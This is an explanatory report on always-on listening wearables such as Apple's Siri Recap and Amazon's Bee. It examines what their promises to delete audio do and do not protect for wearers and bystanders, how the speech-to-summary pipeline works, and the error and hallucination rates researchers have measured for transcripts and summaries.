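# Always-on listening wearables and the limits of deleting the audio

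## What these devices are and what "no audio is stored" means

Always-on listening wearables are watches, wristbands and pendants with microphones that pick up everyday conversation for long stretches and software that turns it into text and then into notes. Several makers promise to delete the audio as soon as the software has processed it, but the notes remain. What privacy does deleting the audio protect, and whose?

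One reporter's experience shows why the question has more than one answer. On 30 November 2026, Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media chatted with a barista while wearing an Apple Watch running Siri Recap, a feature that writes summaries of conversations and, by Apple's account, leaves no sound recording. Cox recounts in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026) that a summary reached his watch and phone about ten minutes later, including how the barista had got a video game cheaply. The watch then summarised the barista's talk with other customers, including their holiday plans, what some friends did while drunk, and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox was typing and had not consciously heard these details.

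Cox is the wearer, the person who owns the device and has agreed to its terms. The barista and the customers are bystanders, meaning anyone else the device hears, whether they are talking with the wearer or just nearby. Cox switched the feature on and can delete the summaries, which the barista did not know existed.

*New Apple Watches have ears* (2026), a blog post from the month of the launch, expects Apple to argue that it saves no recordings, and asks whether a transcription isn't "a type of saving". Apple compares a Siri Recap summary to the notes a person might jot down after a conversation. The comparison is fair enough for Cox's own chat with the barista, but it fits the rest of his afternoon badly, since nobody takes notes on conversations they did not hear.

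### Three kinds of listening device

Almost any gadget with a voice assistant has a live microphone. The useful distinction is what makes the device start keeping something.

Amazon's Echo smart speakers listen for a wake word such as "Alexa" by comparing incoming sound with the word's acoustic pattern. By default, they neither store audio nor send it to the cloud until they detect the word or someone presses a button, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Meta's smart glasses also respond to a spoken phrase, "Hey Meta". Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* explains that the company keeps the resulting recordings and that trained reviewers process some of them to improve its speech technology. A device that records only on command may therefore capture very little audio but still store what it captures.

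With other devices, the wearer starts and stops each recording. TechRadar's *The point isn't that it never misunderstands* reported that wearers of the One earbuds from Plaud, a maker of AI recorders, trigger each recording by hand and are responsible for obtaining consent.

Ambient listening means using a microphone in the background over long periods, without a command for each use. Siri Recap is an example. The wearer can set a schedule by time or place (Apple gives "only at work" and "never at night" as examples), and the watch then picks out conversations without further instruction, so one decision by the wearer covers weeks of conversations with other people.

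Some products don't fit neatly into these categories. Amazon's Bee, a small wearable that takes notes on the day's conversations, has a single button that starts and stops capture, like a dictaphone, and a green light that shows when capture is on. If the wearer doesn't press stop, Bee keeps capturing until there is a long enough silence. That silence is 15 minutes by default, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*, and wearers of the older Pioneer model can extend it to 24 hours. With that setting, one press in the morning can cover the whole day, so it makes more sense to treat Bee as an ambient listener.

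With Live Rewind, the Apple Watch's other conversation feature, the wearer double-presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch. The watch then chimes and shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Although the wearer has to request the text, the words were spoken before the press, so the watch must already be holding those seconds of sound in a rolling buffer, a short memory in which new sound continuously overwrites old sound.

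### From research recorder to pendant

Psychologists had this idea first. In 2001 Matthias Mehl, James Pennebaker and colleagues described the Electronically Activated Recorder, a tape recorder that volunteers carried for two to four days. It automatically recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12 minutes, or about 4% of the day. The researchers wanted to record how people talk when no experimenter is asking them questions, and they had to keep the audio because it was useless until a person listened to it.

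Lifelogging, the practice of recording one's own life as completely as possible, developed among computer engineers at about the same time. The best-known example is MyLifeBits, a Microsoft Research project in which the engineer Gordon Bell stored his papers, photographs, mail and phone calls. Storage was cheap enough by then, but a day of talk takes a day to replay, which is probably one reason audio lifelogging never spread beyond enthusiasts.

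Good speech recognition and large language models made it possible for software to do the listening and produce a page of notes. From 2023, startups announced a series of pins and pendants built on them. In *Bee Here Now*, a review of Amazon's current device, Siegler (2026) criticises the early ones. Siegler found the Humane pin, which projected an image onto the wearer's hand, about ten times too complicated, wrote that the Rabbit "gave good demo, but little else", and thought the Friend pendant was better but too cute and perhaps too creepy. Bee showed its first model at the CES trade fair in January 2025, and Amazon bought the company that July. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents listed the purchase as a privacy concern with no direct harm so far (*Amazon Acquires Bee*, 2025).

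The psychologists' recorder captured a few minutes an hour and kept them as audio. Now, 25 years later, a Bee or an Apple Watch can capture the whole hour, and its maker promises not to keep any of it as audio.

### The main products in late 2026

Apple announced the Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 on 9 September 2026. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasted Apple's approach with the many AI gadgets that record entire conversations. Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026) reported that the two features arrived on 3 November, in the first developer beta of watchOS 27.3. Apple offers them only to adults and only in English, and not in China or, for now, the European Union. Live Rewind chimes, but Siri Recap gives people nearby no cue, as Rijo's *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*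 (2026) noted alongside the age limit.

Amazon launched two new Bee models on 15 October 2026. The Frontier is a $74.99 silicone band worn on the wrist or clothes, and the Eclipse is a $99.99 credit-card-sized device that attaches to the back of a phone (CBS News, *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*). Only the Frontier was on sale at launch, and Amazon gave no date for the Eclipse (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*).

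Friend, a startup founded by Avi Schiffmann, sells a pendant meant more as a companion than a note-taker. The company relaunched it on 30 July 2026, adding a speaker that lets the pendant reply aloud and raising the price from $99 to $249.

Plaud opened pre-orders in August 2026 for the One Explorer Edition, earbuds with their own 4G connection. The company markets them to professionals who want calls and meetings turned into reports.

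Limitless made a pendant that Siegler thought was perhaps the most promising of the early devices. It stored the audio, and wearers could export it. Meta has since bought Limitless and has its own wearable, the Muse Charm, on the way.

### The chain of records

All of these products make one record out of another, and the later records tend to outlive the earlier ones.

| Record | What it holds | Does a deletion promise normally cover it? | Who could learn something from it |
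|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | The digitised sound itself: words, voices, tone, background noise | Yes | The maker or an intruder, for as long as it exists |
| Transcript | A word-for-word text of what people said | No | The wearer, if the product shows it; a thief; a court; anyone the wearer sends it to |
| Condensed text | A shortened transcript, cut down for a language model to work on | No | Whoever runs the servers that receive it, unless the design locks them out |
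| Summary | A shorter text, written by a language model, of what a conversation was about | No | The wearer; people the wearer shows it to; a thief; a court; firms whose services the wearer connects |
| Profile | A lasting description of a person, built from many conversations and other data | No | The same people as for the summary, with far more to go on |

Not every product has all five links. Siri Recap makes a condensed text, which Apple designed to be less than half the length of the transcript, and stops at a summary. Bee keeps both the transcript and the summary, and also builds something close to a profile. Amazon advertises a Bee feature called Daily Insights that points out trends in the wearer's feelings and shifts in their relationships. Bee looks for these patterns in months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health data.

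A voiceprint is a list of numbers that software can use to recognise a speaker, computed directly from the raw audio rather than from the transcript. Siegler had to let Bee learn his voice during set-up. To recognise a voice later, a device has to keep something computed from that voice, and its maker can do this while deleting all the audio.

A "derived record" is anything a maker computes from the audio and keeps, such as a transcript, summary, voiceprint or profile. A deletion promise is a maker's statement that it discards raw audio after processing and never stores it. The wording varies little. Apple says that its features "do not create or store audio recordings" and that it deletes the raw audio after processing. Bee's *Your personal wearable AI* states, "Audio is processed instantly and then deleted." Read literally, both statements imply that the audio exists in the device for a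 time. "Stored" here means kept after the software has finished, and the promise covers only the raw audio in the first row of the table.

Besides promising not to store audio, makers often promise to limit who can read the text made from it. Amazon says that only the customer can open Bee's transcripts and summaries, and that neither Amazon nor Bee can do so unless the customer chooses to share them. The full record still exists, and anyone with the customer's access can read it. Apple says it deletes some of the text as well. According to Apple, the transcript is deleted inside the phone's protected hardware, its servers do not keep the condensed text, and the wearer can have unsaved summaries deleted automatically after up to seven days. Summaries that the wearer saves are kept indefinitely.

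The technology doesn't require makers to delete the audio. Limitless offered deletion as a setting and let wearers choose how long to keep the audio. Friend's pendant keeps its memory of conversations for only about 30 days unless the owner pays $10 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice* (2026). A maker whose customers pay for a memory of what people said probably loses little by deleting the audio, and it no longer has to protect the recordings.

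### Who might learn what

The wearer matters most to a bystander, because the wearer is the one person certain to have access to the notes and usually the one who knows the people in them. Encryption does not keep the wearer out of the notes. The wearer can also learn things from the notes that they did not hear themselves, as Cox found in the café. Siegler's Bee identified his family members, their names and eventually their "wants and needs", although he had never entered their voices. Apple addresses this by advising wearers to consider those around them where a conversation might be private.

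Promises to delete audio most directly concern what the device's maker can learn. Apple and Amazon say they cannot read what their wearables keep. Meta, which uses reviewers, makes no such claim about recordings from its glasses. How much a maker can learn depends on whether its system works as described, which wearers cannot check for themselves.

Wearers can also connect these devices to other firms' services. Bee links to email and calendars, and Amazon (2026) added links to its Alexa+ assistant and, for "personalized shopping", to Amazon.com. If a friend mentions over dinner that she is pregnant, the wearer's decision to connect a shop may spread her news further than she intended.

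Apple points out that it has no recording to produce if any party requests one for a court case. That is true of the audio, if the system works as Apple describes. But a summary the wearer has saved is still a document on a phone, and so is a Bee transcript.

Limitless told customers that nobody could read the audio on a lost pendant without the decryption key. But someone who gets an unlocked phone can read the notes without a key, and can search a year of text in seconds, whereas a year of audio would take a year to play.

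The last group is the people to whom the wearer shows the notes. In October 2026 a hotel charged Siegler for a bar drink he had not ordered. Bee had picked up his conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched his memory, but he doubted that it would count for much in court. The summary may well have been right, but the bartender had no copy of the conversation to check it against, and Apple warns that its own summaries may omit or misinterpret important details.

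## How sound becomes a transcript and a summary

A chain of programs produced the summary of Siegler's talk with the bartender, and only the microphone at the start of the chain picked up the sound in the bar. Hospitals use the same kind of chain in ambient scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) traces how each stage of a scribe works on the output of the stage before it. An early mistake carries through to the later stages because they cannot check it against the original conversation. Researchers seem to have tested scribes more than consumer wearables, so some of the best evidence on errors comes from medicine.

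### What the microphone takes in

Sound is a fast variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals and records each measurement as a number. These numbers are the raw audio. Speech systems usually take 16,000 measurements, or samples, a second, which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, and store each one in 2 bytes. Wind, a sleeve rubbing on the case or a noisy room can obscure words, and later software can then only guess at them.

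Each sample is a single number that combines all the sound reaching the microphone at that instant. The wearer's voice, a friend's voice, an argument at the next table and the radio are mixed together, and the signal contains no record of who has agreed to be recorded, so the microphone cannot capture only those people. In the open, a voice from twice as far away arrives about 6 decibels weaker, so the software is more likely to transcribe it wrongly, but the voice is still in the data. Several microphones working together can favour sound from one direction, but a bystander may well be standing in that direction.

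Software could in principle discard the speech of anyone who had not agreed, but it would have to separate each voice and compare it with a list of people who had. It would therefore process every bystander's voice in order to leave it out. It would also miss people who are only talked about. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), an observation and interview study, points out that scribes capture information about relatives and friends who are mentioned but never consented. For wearables that listen all day, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, recommend visible recording indicators and ways for bystanders to opt out, which leave the decision to people rather than software.

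### Deciding when someone is talking

The device stores the samples in the rolling buffer because its software cannot detect the start of a sentence until part of it has passed. Once the software detects speech, it retrieves the opening words from the buffer. If the buffer is too short, the transcript starts mid-sentence. The device therefore holds all sound for a few seconds, including sound that turns out not to be speech.

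A voice activity detection model decides whether anyone is speaking. It estimates the probability that each slice of sound, a few hundredths of a second long, contains speech. The model is small enough to run all day on a modest battery, and the larger programs start only when the probability passes a threshold. A low threshold lets noises such as clattering dishes through to the speech recogniser, while a high one cuts off quiet speakers and the ends of words.

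The detector tests for speech, whether or not it is part of a conversation, so it accepts a voice from a television as easily as one from across the table. When The Verge, a technology news site, tested Bee, the device treated television dialogue as real conversation. A later program might detect that the lines sound scripted, but the detector's output would not help it do so.

A wristband or pendant has little computing power, so it usually sends audio to a phone or server that can run larger models. According to Kuhn, most commercial scribes send some or all of their data elsewhere for processing. If the connection drops, the device must store the audio until it reconnects, or lose it. So even if a company promises to delete audio after processing, the audio may exist for longer when reception is poor.

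### Turning the audio into notes

The speech recogniser first converts the audio into a chart of how much energy each frequency carries every hundredth of a second. The model's encoder condenses the chart, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece by both the sound and what would plausibly follow the words already written. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, works this way and is still very widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one large version.

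Context helps the decoder with mumbled words and with pairs like "their" and "there", but it also lets the decoder keep writing when there is nothing to transcribe. Zolkepli explains that the decoder is itself a language model, and when the sound contains little information, it writes fluent text because its training rewarded that. It has no symbol for silence, so it can only stop writing, which it does badly.

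Diarization splits the recording by speaker. *Nemotron 3 Diarization* (Medennikov, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that can do this while people are still talking. It processes the audio in short chunks and gives each voice a slot, in order of first appearance. A small cache keeps numerical traces of each speaker, about 21 seconds' worth in total, so that someone who speaks again after a silence gets the same slot. The system has eight slots, twice as many as its predecessor, so a ninth speaker would not get one. While the conversation lasts, the cache holds traces of bystanders' voices as well as the wearer's.

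At this point the speakers are labeled only "Speaker A" and "Speaker B". If the wearer enrolled by speaking to the device during set-up, the software compares each speaker with the wearer's voiceprint and labels a close enough match as the wearer. If the threshold is strict, the software may not recognize a wearer who has a cold, and if it is loose, the software may attribute a brother's remarks to the wearer. The software can name the other speakers without voiceprints because people call each other by name. Bee probably worked out who was who in Siegler's family this way.

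Finally, a language model receives the labelled transcript, with instructions on what kind of text to produce, and writes the summary. Kuhn lists errors that arise in medical notes at this stage or just before it. A doctor's question can turn into a statement by the patient, and a relative's illness into the patient's own. A symptom the patient denied may appear as present. Sometimes the note keeps a detail that the patient corrected a minute later. The note reads smoothly in every case, which makes a doctor less likely to look for the mistake.

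### How much deletion removes

Raw audio at 16,000 samples a second and 2 bytes a sample takes up 32,000 bytes a second, so a 15-second buffer holds 480 kB and a 16-hour day takes up about 1.84 GB. If the device picks up three hours of speech that day at 150 words a minute, the transcript is 27,000 words long. At about six characters a word, including the space, it takes up 0.16 MB.

A device that deletes the audio but keeps the transcript removes over 99.9 percent of the bytes while keeping nearly all the words. This figure somewhat overstates how compact the text is, because much of the day's audio is silence or noise and real products compress sound. But even at 24 kilobits a second, a common rate for good-quality speech, the day's audio takes up about 173 MB, roughly a thousand times as much as the transcript. A year of such transcripts would take up 59 MB, about as much as half an hour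 of raw audio.

Tone of voice, accent and background noise go with the audio, and so does the means of finding out whether the words are right.

### Words nobody said

Speech recognisers get names wrong, drop small words and sometimes add whole sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Whisper in spring 2023 on 13,140 short clips from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In 187 clips, or 1.4 percent, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38 percent of these additions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made-up illnesses. When one speaker retold a story in which a girl asks her father to rescue a cat from a tree, Whisper added "That's my daughter," which a wearable's notes could record as a fact about the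 speaker's family.

The clips averaged about 10 seconds, so at the same rate three hours of talk would contain around 15 invented passages. This estimate is rough. The recogniser was a 2023 version of Whisper, and two in five clips came from people with aphasia, whose longer pauses made invented text more likely. But the interviews were probably clearer than what a pendant would pick up in a kitchen.

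Later studies tested sound with no speech in it, where any text is an error. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, wrote words for 61.9 percent of clips of a quiet room, 97 percent of music clips and 89.9 percent of clips of other sounds. These runs tested the recogniser unaided, without the decoder's usual fallback for doubtful passages or a voice activity detector in front. The rate depends heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes 40.3 percent for the same model from a 2025 study. Newer recognisers do better but still make up text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), the speech models Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of files that should have produced none.

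Training can reduce these invented words, but crude training can also make the model miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained on non-speech sound, wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the quiet clips, but it recovered just 41.1 percent of a set of phrases that people had actually spoken, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. Zolkepli argues that it had learned to write less without learning to tell speech from silence. When Zolkepli trained Whisper on both empty clips and clips of people saying the commonly invented phrases, the best version wrote words for 2.4 percent of the quiet clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the phrases. It still wrote words for nearly half of the real recordings without voices.

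A detector in front of the recogniser blocks much of this, but it can't help once people are talking. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading recognisers on real speech from company earnings calls and had listeners mark any text with no counterpart in the sound. All seven invented text, in 21 to 44 percent of the clips. The researchers had picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Over half of the inventions came from each model's ten most common phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", which would do little harm in a summary. But even among the models that mostly added harmless filler, a language model judged that more than a quarter of the inventions seriously distorted the meaning. Some appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost perfect.

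Replacing the speech recogniser with a general model that accepts sound directly does not remove the risk of invented speech. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports how several such models replied when asked what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since replaced by newer models, answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." Only one model, a smaller one, correctly replied that there was white noise.

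### The wrong speaker

A transcript with every word right can still mislead if it credits words to the wrong person. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on recordings of real conversations. A word counted as an error if the system missed it, misheard it, invented it, gave it to the wrong speaker or placed it more than five seconds from where it belonged.

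| Recording | People | Overlapping talk | Error rate, best system with one microphone | Error rate, best system with seven or more microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 2 | 14% | 14.7% | 10.1% |
| Office meetings | 3 to 7 | 29% | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| Dinner parties | 4 | 25% | 36.8% | 25.0% |

A wearable is closer to the one-microphone column. It will probably do better on the wearer, whose mouth is near, than on everybody else.

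Most errors come from people talking at the same time. In the office meetings, about a third of the segments contained overlapping speech, and those segments produced about 90 percent of the errors. One system often kept the dominant voice and dropped the other. Another identified more than 50 speakers at some of the four-person dinners. A single wrong word can also reverse the meaning, as when "it is lovely" was transcribed as "it is not" in one meeting.

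Diarization has improved since. On office meetings recorded with one microphone, Medennikov and colleagues report that their system got about 11 percent of speaking time wrong when it could wait 30 seconds before labelling, and 14.5 percent when it had to label speech within a third of a second. When they fed its labels to a recogniser working almost live, the transcript's error rate, by the same kind of measure as in the table, was 31.7 percent, compared with 51.4 percent using labels from the older four-speaker system and 26.3 percent using perfect labels. Better diarization removes a large part of the error, but the recogniser accounts for most of what is left.

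Speech recognisers make more errors with some speakers than others. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial recognisers and found word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a control group. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the gap may have changed. Kuhn cites work on home nursing visits in which recognisers did worse on Black patients than on white patients. A wearable's notes are more likely to misquote a bystander whose speech the recogniser handles badly.

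Everyday recordings may be harder to transcribe than the recordings in any of these tests. Zheng and colleagues tried to transcribe the sound from a dataset of first-person video in which six people filmed their daily lives for a week. Because of the noise and the long stretches without conversation, they could not extract coherent transcripts, so they had a language model write dialogues from summaries of the events instead. Makers of wearables have presumably tuned their systems for such conditions, but outsiders can't easily judge how well this works.

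### What the summary loses

Summarising leaves out many of the transcript's mistakes but adds some of its own. Kuhn reviews a test of five scribes on 14 simulated consultations, in which the finished notes left out or got wrong an average of 26.3 percent of the key medical facts. Only about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the notes, presumably because a short note has no room for most of them. Omissions made up about three quarters of the mistakes in the notes. In another set of simulations, with two commercial products, 70 percent of the draft notes had at least one error. These figures do not apply directly to Bee or Siri Recap, because scripted conversations are tidier than real ones and a medical note has stricter requirements than a reminder of what a friend said.

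A summary also limits what anyone can find out later. Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking questions about a simulated year of conversations, using the same language model to answer them each time. A simple system that stored and searched the dialogue itself answered 46 percent of the open questions correctly. One that compressed the text to 62 percent of its length answered 40 percent correctly, and one that kept only short factual statements, 35 percent of the length, answered 20 percent correctly. These results give a wearer who pays for a good memory a reason to keep the transcript, but a bystander would probably see them as a reason to delete it.

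### Checking a record with no recording

Researchers found the invented passages by going back to the audio, which is impossible once a device has deleted it. Koenecke and colleagues ran each clip through Whisper twice, because the invented passages usually changed between runs while the transcription of real speech stayed much the same. Barański and colleagues had two people listen to every clip, with a third to settle disagreements, and the listeners often found that the official transcripts of the calls were also wrong.

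Before deleting the audio, a wearable could check the transcript for errors and mark doubtful passages. The best detector in the *HALAS* tests, which uses the recogniser's internal state, caught 58.5 percent of the clips with invented text, and a little over half of its alarms were correct. On material this hard, such a check would still miss about four in ten clips with invented text, and the invented passages would look like the rest of the transcript.

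Doctors and engineers have argued over this trade-off since at least 2024. That October, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that Nabla erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". Nabla estimated that its Whisper-based scribe had handled 7 million medical visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla replied that doctors have to edit and approve each note. This reply is partly convincing, since the doctor was in the room and is responsible for the note, but it is weaker for omissions, which Kuhn thinks are harder to spot than wrong statements because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

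Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, accept that prompt deletion is best for privacy but note that immediate deletion rules out checking the transcript later. They suggest keeping the audio under restricted access until the clinician has approved the transcript, or for a short fixed period for spot checks, and then deleting it irreversibly. Patients would know about the delay. This is a policy argument that nobody has yet tested at scale. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues that deleting verbatim records can erase the patient's own account and leave only the clinic's version. It also concedes that a stored transcript is a target for hackers and can cause legal trouble if it differs from the final note.

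Another approach is to link each note to its source. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built a memory assistant for people with memory loss. They point out that these users have no independent record to check its answers against. Each stored item links to the part of the transcript it came from, and the software is designed to decline to answer when no stored item supports a reply. A wearer could use such a link to catch a summary that misrepresents the transcript, but not a sentence that the speech recogniser made up, because the link would lead to that same sentence. Apple says it deletes the transcript as well as the audio, so a Siri Recap summary has no source to link to.

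No one has to approve a wearable's summary the way the doctor must approve the note. The wearer can compare a summary with their own memory, as Siegler did with his bar bill, but only for conversations they took part in. Cox had no memory of what the customers in the café said. The customers could have corrected a mistake about their own holiday plans, but they didn't know the summary existed.

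## Two products that delete the audio: Apple Watch and Amazon Bee

Apple and Amazon both promise to delete the audio, but they keep very different amounts of text. An hour of steady talk is about 9,000 words. Amazon's Bee keeps a full transcript and a summary, while Apple's Siri Recap leaves the wearer with a title, a short summary and some key points.

### What Apple's listening features have in common

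Siri Recap and Live Rewind are two of the four features that Apple calls Audio Intelligence. The other two are Sound Recognition, which alerts the wearer to sirens, alarms and doorbells, and Music Recognition, which names a song playing nearby. All four are off by default. Apple explains how they work on a support page and in an 11-page paper, the "Audio Intelligence Privacy Overview". WIRED and 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work* quote the paper.

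Each feature begins in the Secure Exclave, a compartment in the watch's chip that handles sensor data out of the operating system's reach. Sound from the microphone enters a buffer there, and Apple says that apps, the wearer and Apple itself cannot access it. This goes further than a promise to delete recordings, because Apple should never receive the sound. A company that does receive recordings could change its policy or fail to delete some of them.

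Fortuna (2026), who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, finds this kind of protection more convincing than a policy. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, Fortuna expects that even a complete copy of the phone's storage would contain no audio, if the design works as Apple describes.

Sound Recognition sends nothing off the watch, according to WIRED. Music Recognition computes an acoustic signature, a compact description that Apple says nobody can turn back into the original sound. The watch sends the signature to Shazam, Apple's music-identification service, only if the wearer looks up the song. Speech is harder to protect this way because the wearer wants the words themselves.

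### Live Rewind

Once the wearer turns on Live Rewind, the rolling buffer runs continuously, but the system transcribes nothing until the wearer double-presses the Digital Crown. The watch then plays the chime, even if it is on silent or connected to headphones, and shows a full-screen animation with a microphone symbol. It sends the last 15 seconds of sound from its Secure Exclave to the one in the paired iPhone. The phone transcribes the sound, deletes it and sends the text back to the watch. If the watch can't reach the phone, the transfer fails, the watch deletes the sound and the wearer gets no text.

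At 150 words a minute, 15 seconds of speech is about 38 words, or two or three sentences. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the watch's display dims, unless the wearer saves it to the Siri app or asks Siri about it. Either way, it then goes to Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple designed to process requests without keeping them. A saved snippet quotes the speech word for word without the speaker's name, and the wearer can copy it to Notes, Journal or other apps.

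Apple writes that Live Rewind "only activates" when the wearer double-presses the Crown. The press starts the transcription, but the buffer must already be running. Tsai (2026), in *Audio Intelligence*, quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who reached the same conclusion.

The chime therefore sounds after the words have been spoken. A bystander who hears it can object or change the subject, but cannot stop the wearer from reading the last sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), a summary of Cox's article, reports that he found the chime quiet and that people in the middle of a conversation sometimes missed it. In one café, Cox could not hear it himself.

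A wearer could press the Crown every 15 seconds, save each snippet and assemble a nearly full transcript. But the watch would chime four times a minute, which most people would notice. Apple also sets daily limits on features that use its servers, including Live Rewind.

### Siri Recap

Siri Recap runs for hours without a press, and the sound passes through more steps:

1. A small AI model on the watch checks whether a conversation has started. It does not transcribe anything.
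2. If it detects a conversation, sound flows into the buffer in the watch's Secure Exclave.
3. The watch encrypts the sound, sends it over a protected Bluetooth link to the Secure Exclave in the paired iPhone, and deletes its own copy.
4. The phone decrypts the sound and transcribes it. A language model on the phone shortens the transcript to less than half its length, and the phone deletes the sound.
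5. A safety model screens the shortened text and takes out potentially harmful terms.
6. The phone encrypts the shortened text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, along with some contextual information.
7. Apple's models there write a title and a summary, and the servers send these back to the phone and the watch, again encrypted.

The contextual information includes what the wearer's device is playing, so the model can tell a podcast from a conversation. It also includes calendar data, which helps with the title. The phone adds a label such as home, work or school, along with the city, state and country, and sometimes a type of place, such as "grocery store" or "park". Apple says it leaves out the precise location and names of specific places.

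The wearer already knows this context, so it matters more for what the servers receive and for anyone who later reads the summary. The calendar entry seems the most revealing item. Apple designed Siri Recap not to label who said what, but an entry titled "Lunch with Anna" may well reveal who was talking. Apple does not describe such a case, and the filters might catch some names.

Apple says independent experts can verify that Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing. According to Fortuna, the servers delete even the finished summary as soon as they return it.

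The shortening in step 4 removes filler words, repetition, what Apple considers non-essential language, and anything "suggestive of conversation tone". This improves privacy because Apple's servers receive less information about how people spoke, but it can also change the meaning. If someone says "I could kill him" about a brother who forgot to buy milk, the tone shows that it is a joke. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, raises this worry in IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), a reprint of a CNN reporter's test. She argues that much of a conversation's meaning comes from suggestion and tone.

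### What remains on the wearer's devices

At the end of this process, the wearer gets a summary in the Siri app. It has no speaker labels, not even "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", but it can include names mentioned in the conversation, as when someone says "John told me he's leaving his wife". John may be miles away, and since the watch never picked up his voice, nothing Apple does to the audio could protect him.

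The summaries sync between the wearer's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple says it does not hold the encryption keys as long as the wearer uses two-factor authentication and a device passcode. Deleting a summary removes it from all synced devices. The wearer can export summaries to other apps, and a copy in Notes or someone else's inbox presumably remains after the wearer deletes the original.

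Wearers can edit the summaries too. This lets them correct mistakes, but a wearer could also change the summary of what a friend said. With the audio and transcript deleted, the friend would have no original to compare with the edited version.

Apple is less clear about when the summaries expire. A heading on its support page says that data "auto-deletes if you take no action", but the text below it says only that the wearer can set summaries to delete automatically after up to seven days. Bot Mutiny lists the choices as one, three or seven days. Either way, only the wearer decides whether to keep a summary permanently.

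### What Apple filters out

Apple says it designed Siri Recap to leave out harmful content, such as hateful speech or language that promotes self-harm. The feature is also meant to omit financial data, government-issued identity numbers, passwords and other authentication data, and "select personal identifiers". In a footnote, Apple says that "automated filtering may not remove all sensitive information".

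Most of these categories cover information a thief could use, such as card numbers and passwords. Filtering them out does much less to protect what people say in confidence. Apple's examples do not include illness, pregnancy, an affair or trouble at work, which are the kinds of things people most often ask others to keep quiet. A filter could hardly remove these without making the feature useless, because a wearer who wants help remembering a friend's news wants these details. So even a filter that worked perfectly would let through much of what a bystander would want kept private.

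Apple's other safeguards limit when Siri Recap listens. It pauses while the wearer listens to something through headphones paired with the phone or watch, or has noise cancellation on in Apple's AirPods or Beats headphones. Apple's reason is that Siri Recap should focus on conversations the wearer is taking part in. The pause also protects bystanders, such as those on a train where many commuters wear headphones, but Siri Recap can resume when the wearer takes the headphones off.

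Apple's minimum age of 18 applies only to wearers, so a watch on a parent's wrist at a children's birthday party can still pick up the children's voices.

### What happened when reporters wore it

Cox wore a Series 12 watch running the latest beta software throughout Thanksgiving weekend 2026, with Siri Recap set to listen all day. Much of what it summarised was mundane, such as his plans for a video game and dinner. It also summarised his partner's therapy session, including specific things discussed, and parts of a phone call his partner took in another room. "Oh Jesus," the partner said on seeing the therapy summary. On the Monday, in the café, the watch summarised the barista's talk with other customers.

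Deleting the audio prevented Apple from listening to the session and a thief from stealing a recording, but it did not protect the partner's privacy, because Cox could still read a summary of the session. According to Bot Mutiny, the partner said that the summary was not accurate, and Cox found errors in other summaries. A wrong summary of a therapy session could do as much harm as an accurate one, and only the patient and the therapist could correct it.

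Apple says that Siri Recap uses "signals like speech duration and intelligibility" to favour the wearer's own conversations over those of people passing by. Cox disputes this, writing, "That isn't the reality." When he asked Apple about it, the company repeated lines from its website, including that Siri Recap summarises the conversation most audible to the wearer. Apple gives the example of a lecture in a quiet room, where the feature summarises what the lecturer says.

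The lecture example suggests why the café and the therapy session went wrong. A student at a lecture is silent while somebody else talks clearly and at length, as is a man typing in a café while the barista chats, or someone sitting at home while a partner talks to a therapist. The two signals that Apple names describe the speech and don't show whether the wearer is part of the conversation. Favouring one conversation over another also helps only when there are two to choose from, and Cox was not talking to anyone while he typed.

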